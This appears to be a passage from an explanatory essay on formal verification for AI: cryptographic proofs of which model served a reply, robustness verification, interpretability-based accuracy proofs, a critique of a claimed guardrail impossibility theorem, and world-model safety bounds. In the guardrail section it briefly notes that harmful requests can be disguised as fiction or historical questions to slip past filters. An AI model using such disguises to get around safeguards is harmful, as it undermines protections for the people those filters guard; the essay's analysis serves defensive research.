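It may seem impossible to check an enormous computation without repeating it, but a classic trick for multiplying matrices, which is most of what a transformer does, shows how this can work. Suppose someone claims that AB = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Recomputing AB in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

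A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 3n² multiplications, which is 300 million instead of a trillion when n is 10,000. A wrong C fails the test for almost every r. Modern cryptographic proofs extend this kind of random check to whole computations and hide the secret parts.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens is 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds.

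These proofs have quickly become more efficient. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much computing as a normal run on average, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, compared with about nine seconds for FlashProve.

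Proving every reply would still be far too expensive for most services, but an auditor could demand proofs for a random sample after the provider had sent its replies. Proving one reply in a thousand would add less than 10% to the computing bill. If the provider had secretly used another model for 10,000 replies, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it.

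Claude helped to build FlashProve. Constantin reports that, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main guarantees in Lean: a correct proof always passes, a cheating provider has only a negligible chance of passing, and the proof doesn't reveal the model's weights. Cryptographic guarantees like these usually assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve.

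The paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs are three versions of the system, and Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. The team wrote one checker in Lean and proved that it accepts only what the theorem covers. A faster C++ checker agreed with it on every test. Someone still has to read the Lean statements by hand, and the software that generates the proofs isn't formally verified. A bug in that software shouldn't let a false proof through, because the checker would reject it, but the bug could leak information about the weights.

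FlashProve establishes a model's identity. If an independent evaluator has tested the model with a given fingerprint, customers can confirm they are getting that model. Constantin adds that regulators could check whether a provider's chips were serving approved models, though this is harder because a proof about one reply doesn't show what else the chip was doing. AI-written proofs helped the team trust the protocol, but they can't eliminate the computing that each new reply requires.

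### Small changes to an input

In 2013 Christian Szegedy, who later co-wrote the framework for guaranteed safe AI, and his colleagues found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make an accurate neural network misclassify it. The opposite property, robustness, has a precise definition. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it for a network f and a particular input a as

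for every x, if ‖x − a‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(a)‖ ≤ δ

Here ‖x − a‖ measures how far x is from a, and ε and δ are small numbers. A proof covers every image in a small region around a, including those nobody has tested, but it doesn't cover a new photograph outside that region. It also doesn't show that the network classifies images well, since a network that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust.

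The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, uses networks that advise an aircraft on avoiding another one. Each network takes five measurements, such as distance and relative speed, and chooses one of five recommendations. One property to verify is that the network never recommends "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers can state this property mathematically because the inputs are physical quantities. When the input is an image, they have to state properties in terms of pixels, even though they care about objects such as pedestrians. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Nobody has a mathematical definition of the images a car's camera will capture, so researchers usually verify only small regions around the training examples.

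Proving such properties is also hard. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on, which gives 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating limits on each neuron's output, but these limits can be much too loose. For example, if x is between 0 and 1 and the verifier treats the two copies of x in x − x as unrelated, it calculates a range of −1 to 1, even though the answer is always 0. Such errors grow from layer to layer. The verifier then has to split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

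Verification tools have improved a great deal. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, while the field's annual competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million. Llama 4 Maverick is almost 3,000 times larger than VGG-16 and accepts far more varied inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The idea of a "small change" also doesn't mean much for language, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

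Better provers would help in two limited ways. The standard formats for networks and their properties have no formal definition, and one of them describes a basic operation, convolution, in a single sentence. Verifiers therefore check a translated copy of the network, and researchers have found discrepancies between the copy's exact arithmetic and the original's rounded arithmetic. AI could write the missing definitions and prove that the translation is correct. Donaldson also expects AI to speed up research on verification algorithms, because trying out an idea and proving it sound now takes much less work. Developers of language models would still need a useful property to verify.

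Equivalence, a property that requires two networks to give similar outputs for the same input, avoids part of this problem. A company that had compressed a model to make it cheaper to run could use the original as the specification, but the compressed model would keep the original's faults.

### Why short proofs need explanations

A proof about a network's accuracy could consist of testing every input. Suppose a small transformer has to pick the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. With 20 numbers there are more than 10^36, which is too many to test, so the proof has to use some fact about how the network works.

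In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied this with 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They used mechanistic interpretability to work out how the networks did it, and turned their explanations into 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that accuracy was at least a certain level. Proofs based on a better understanding of the network could be shorter, or guarantee a higher accuracy for the same length. Interpretability researchers can therefore use such proofs as a strict test of an explanation, because a vague explanation yields a long proof or a useless guarantee.

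The main difficulty was the part of the weights that the explanation left out. It looked like noise, which mostly cancels out in practice. If 100 small errors are each 0.01 in size with random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. After several layers, the guarantee may be worthless even though the network works well.

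Later that year, Gross and other collaborators applied the method to networks that had learned to combine pairs of elements from a group with 120 elements, which has only 14,400 possible pairs. Their proof ran about three times faster than testing every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for just under half of the networks. This was progress, since explanations from earlier work gave no useful guarantee, but the task is far simpler than what a language model does.

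The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has tried a weaker kind of argument, in which a researcher may assume that the unexplained parts of a network are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. The errors in the example would then count as about 0.1. The result is an estimate that a later argument can overturn. That may be acceptable for ordinary accuracy, but it is risky if the concern is that training has hidden something harmful in the weights.

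An AI that is good at proofs might also be good at finding explanations, and it can try far more than people can. But it can find a short proof only if one exists. The Riemann proof had a far shorter version, which researchers at Anthropic soon found, but nobody knows whether a large language model's weights have enough structure to allow a short proof about its behaviour. Gross and Agrawal have since founded Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the proofs about 123 software libraries.

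### A Gödel-style argument about guardrails

In June 2026 the American standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. If the proof were correct, nobody could prove that a chatbot will refuse all requests for help with a weapon, however easy proofs became to produce.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's theorem from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Take any policy that bans certain prompts. The set of banned prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. Now let x be a banned prompt, and consider the statement

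every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

For any n, there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so they can output only finitely many prompts. Suppose a checker accepted a proof that no program of n bits or fewer outputs some banned prompt x. Someone could then write a program that searches through all banned prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts such a proof, and then outputs that proof's prompt. The program has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code. If n is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long. But it outputs a prompt that was supposedly proved impossible for any program of a million bits or fewer to output. A reliable checker can therefore never accept such a proof, although the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

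This argument is sound, but it concerns how briefly a program can describe a prompt, so it doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. The x in his argument is itself a prompt that the policy blocks. For example, a chatbot could accept only a hundred approved questions and refuse everything else. It would ban infinitely many prompts, so Chaitin's limit would apply to it, but no prompt could get past its filter.

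Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which have a maximum prompt length. It has the same gap, and in one of its two cases the statement is false, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This is sensible because people can disguise a harmful request in countless ways, for example as fiction or as a historical question. He also cites experiments in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Those experiments are much better evidence against current guardrails than the theorem is.

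*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a broader claim, based partly on Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The paper argues that this obstacle also arises when a system modifies itself, when a more capable system supervises it, and even when people settle for a practical, bounded scheme.

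Rice's theorem rules out a universal safety checker, but the seL4 team didn't need one because it only had to verify the kernel it had designed. A checker can also reject every program it fails to verify, including some safe ones, as type checkers in programming languages do. The impossibility results are a better argument against expecting a definite answer about the safety of every trained network.

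None of these results rules out a bound on the probability of harm. A guarantee that at most one prompt in a million causes harm still allows some harmful prompts. Such a guarantee is mainly useful for ordinary users, because an attacker who can search through millions of prompts will eventually find the harmful ones. Protection against attackers requires either a guarantee that covers every prompt or a limit on what the model can do after an attack succeeds.

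### Actions in the world

For a general AI system, a guarantee of the kind proposed in 2024 would have this form:

in every world that the model allows, the probability of harm is at most ε

A prover can't start verifying an AI assistant without a world model and a specification, and no one has either. Suppose someone asks the assistant whether she can take two medicines together. Whether the answer harms her depends on her kidneys, what she forgot to mention, and whether a pharmacist intervenes. The world model would have to cover all this, and the same kind of detail for every other subject people ask about. The specification would have to define how to weigh a small risk of side effects against a night of pain.

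One reply is that physics already provides the world model. Omohundro argues that the known laws of particle physics and gravity account for everything in ordinary human experience. Even if they do, almost nobody can calculate with them at everyday scales. Simulating even a single oxygen nucleus, which has 16 protons and neutrons, from the basic theory of quarks appears to be beyond current supercomputers. Engineers instead use separate approximations for fluids, metals and semiconductors, and rely on measurements to learn where each one is accurate. An AI could write these approximations in Lean, but it couldn't replace the measurements.

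The required bound is also extremely small. If a system takes a million actions a day and people want less than a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a year, a simple calculation allows each action a risk of about 3 in 100 billion. Testing can't establish this. It would take roughly 100 billion trials without a catastrophe, or 300 years at a million a day. The bound must therefore come mostly from the world model, and the model may be wrong:

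probability of harm ≤ ε + probability that the world model is wrong

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model leaves out something important, then proving an ε of 3 in 100 billion still leaves a total bound of about one in a thousand. A better prover can reduce ε, but lowering the one-in-a-thousand chance requires evidence about the world.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI answer that they can begin with narrow domains, such as the insulin pump, where doctors have measured most of what matters. They can also use conservative models that allow for more possibilities than are likely to occur. The proof then covers more situations, but a very conservative model will rule out almost every useful action.

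In 2024 Bengio and several colleagues worked on a probabilistic version of this idea, in which an AI considers many theories of the world and judges an action by a cautious theory that is still plausible. Suppose one theory with 95% probability puts a new drug's risk at 0.1%, and another with 5% probability puts it at 30%. The average risk is 1.6%, which might look acceptable. A cautious system would use the 30% figure and refuse until it had more evidence. This approach handles uncertainty between known theories well, but the guarantee assumes the true theory is among those the AI considers.

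The most practical approach is to prove something about each action instead of the model that proposes it. Suppose an AI proposes disconnecting a power line for repairs. It could attach a proof that, according to the grid's circuit equations, no other line will exceed its current limit for any demand in the expected range. A small program checks the proof, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers already know the equations and the limits, but the limits are lower on hot days, and the proof must account for everything the AI has already switched.

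Cheaper and faster proofs clearly help with controllers for physical systems, which may need thousands of proofs a day, some within seconds. A controller also needs a safe fallback for when a proof doesn't arrive in time. A grid operator can often leave a power line connected, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Equations describe how grids and aircraft behave, but there are none like them for the effects of an email that asks a nurse to change a patient's dose, so an assistant allowed to send only emails proven harmless couldn't send any.
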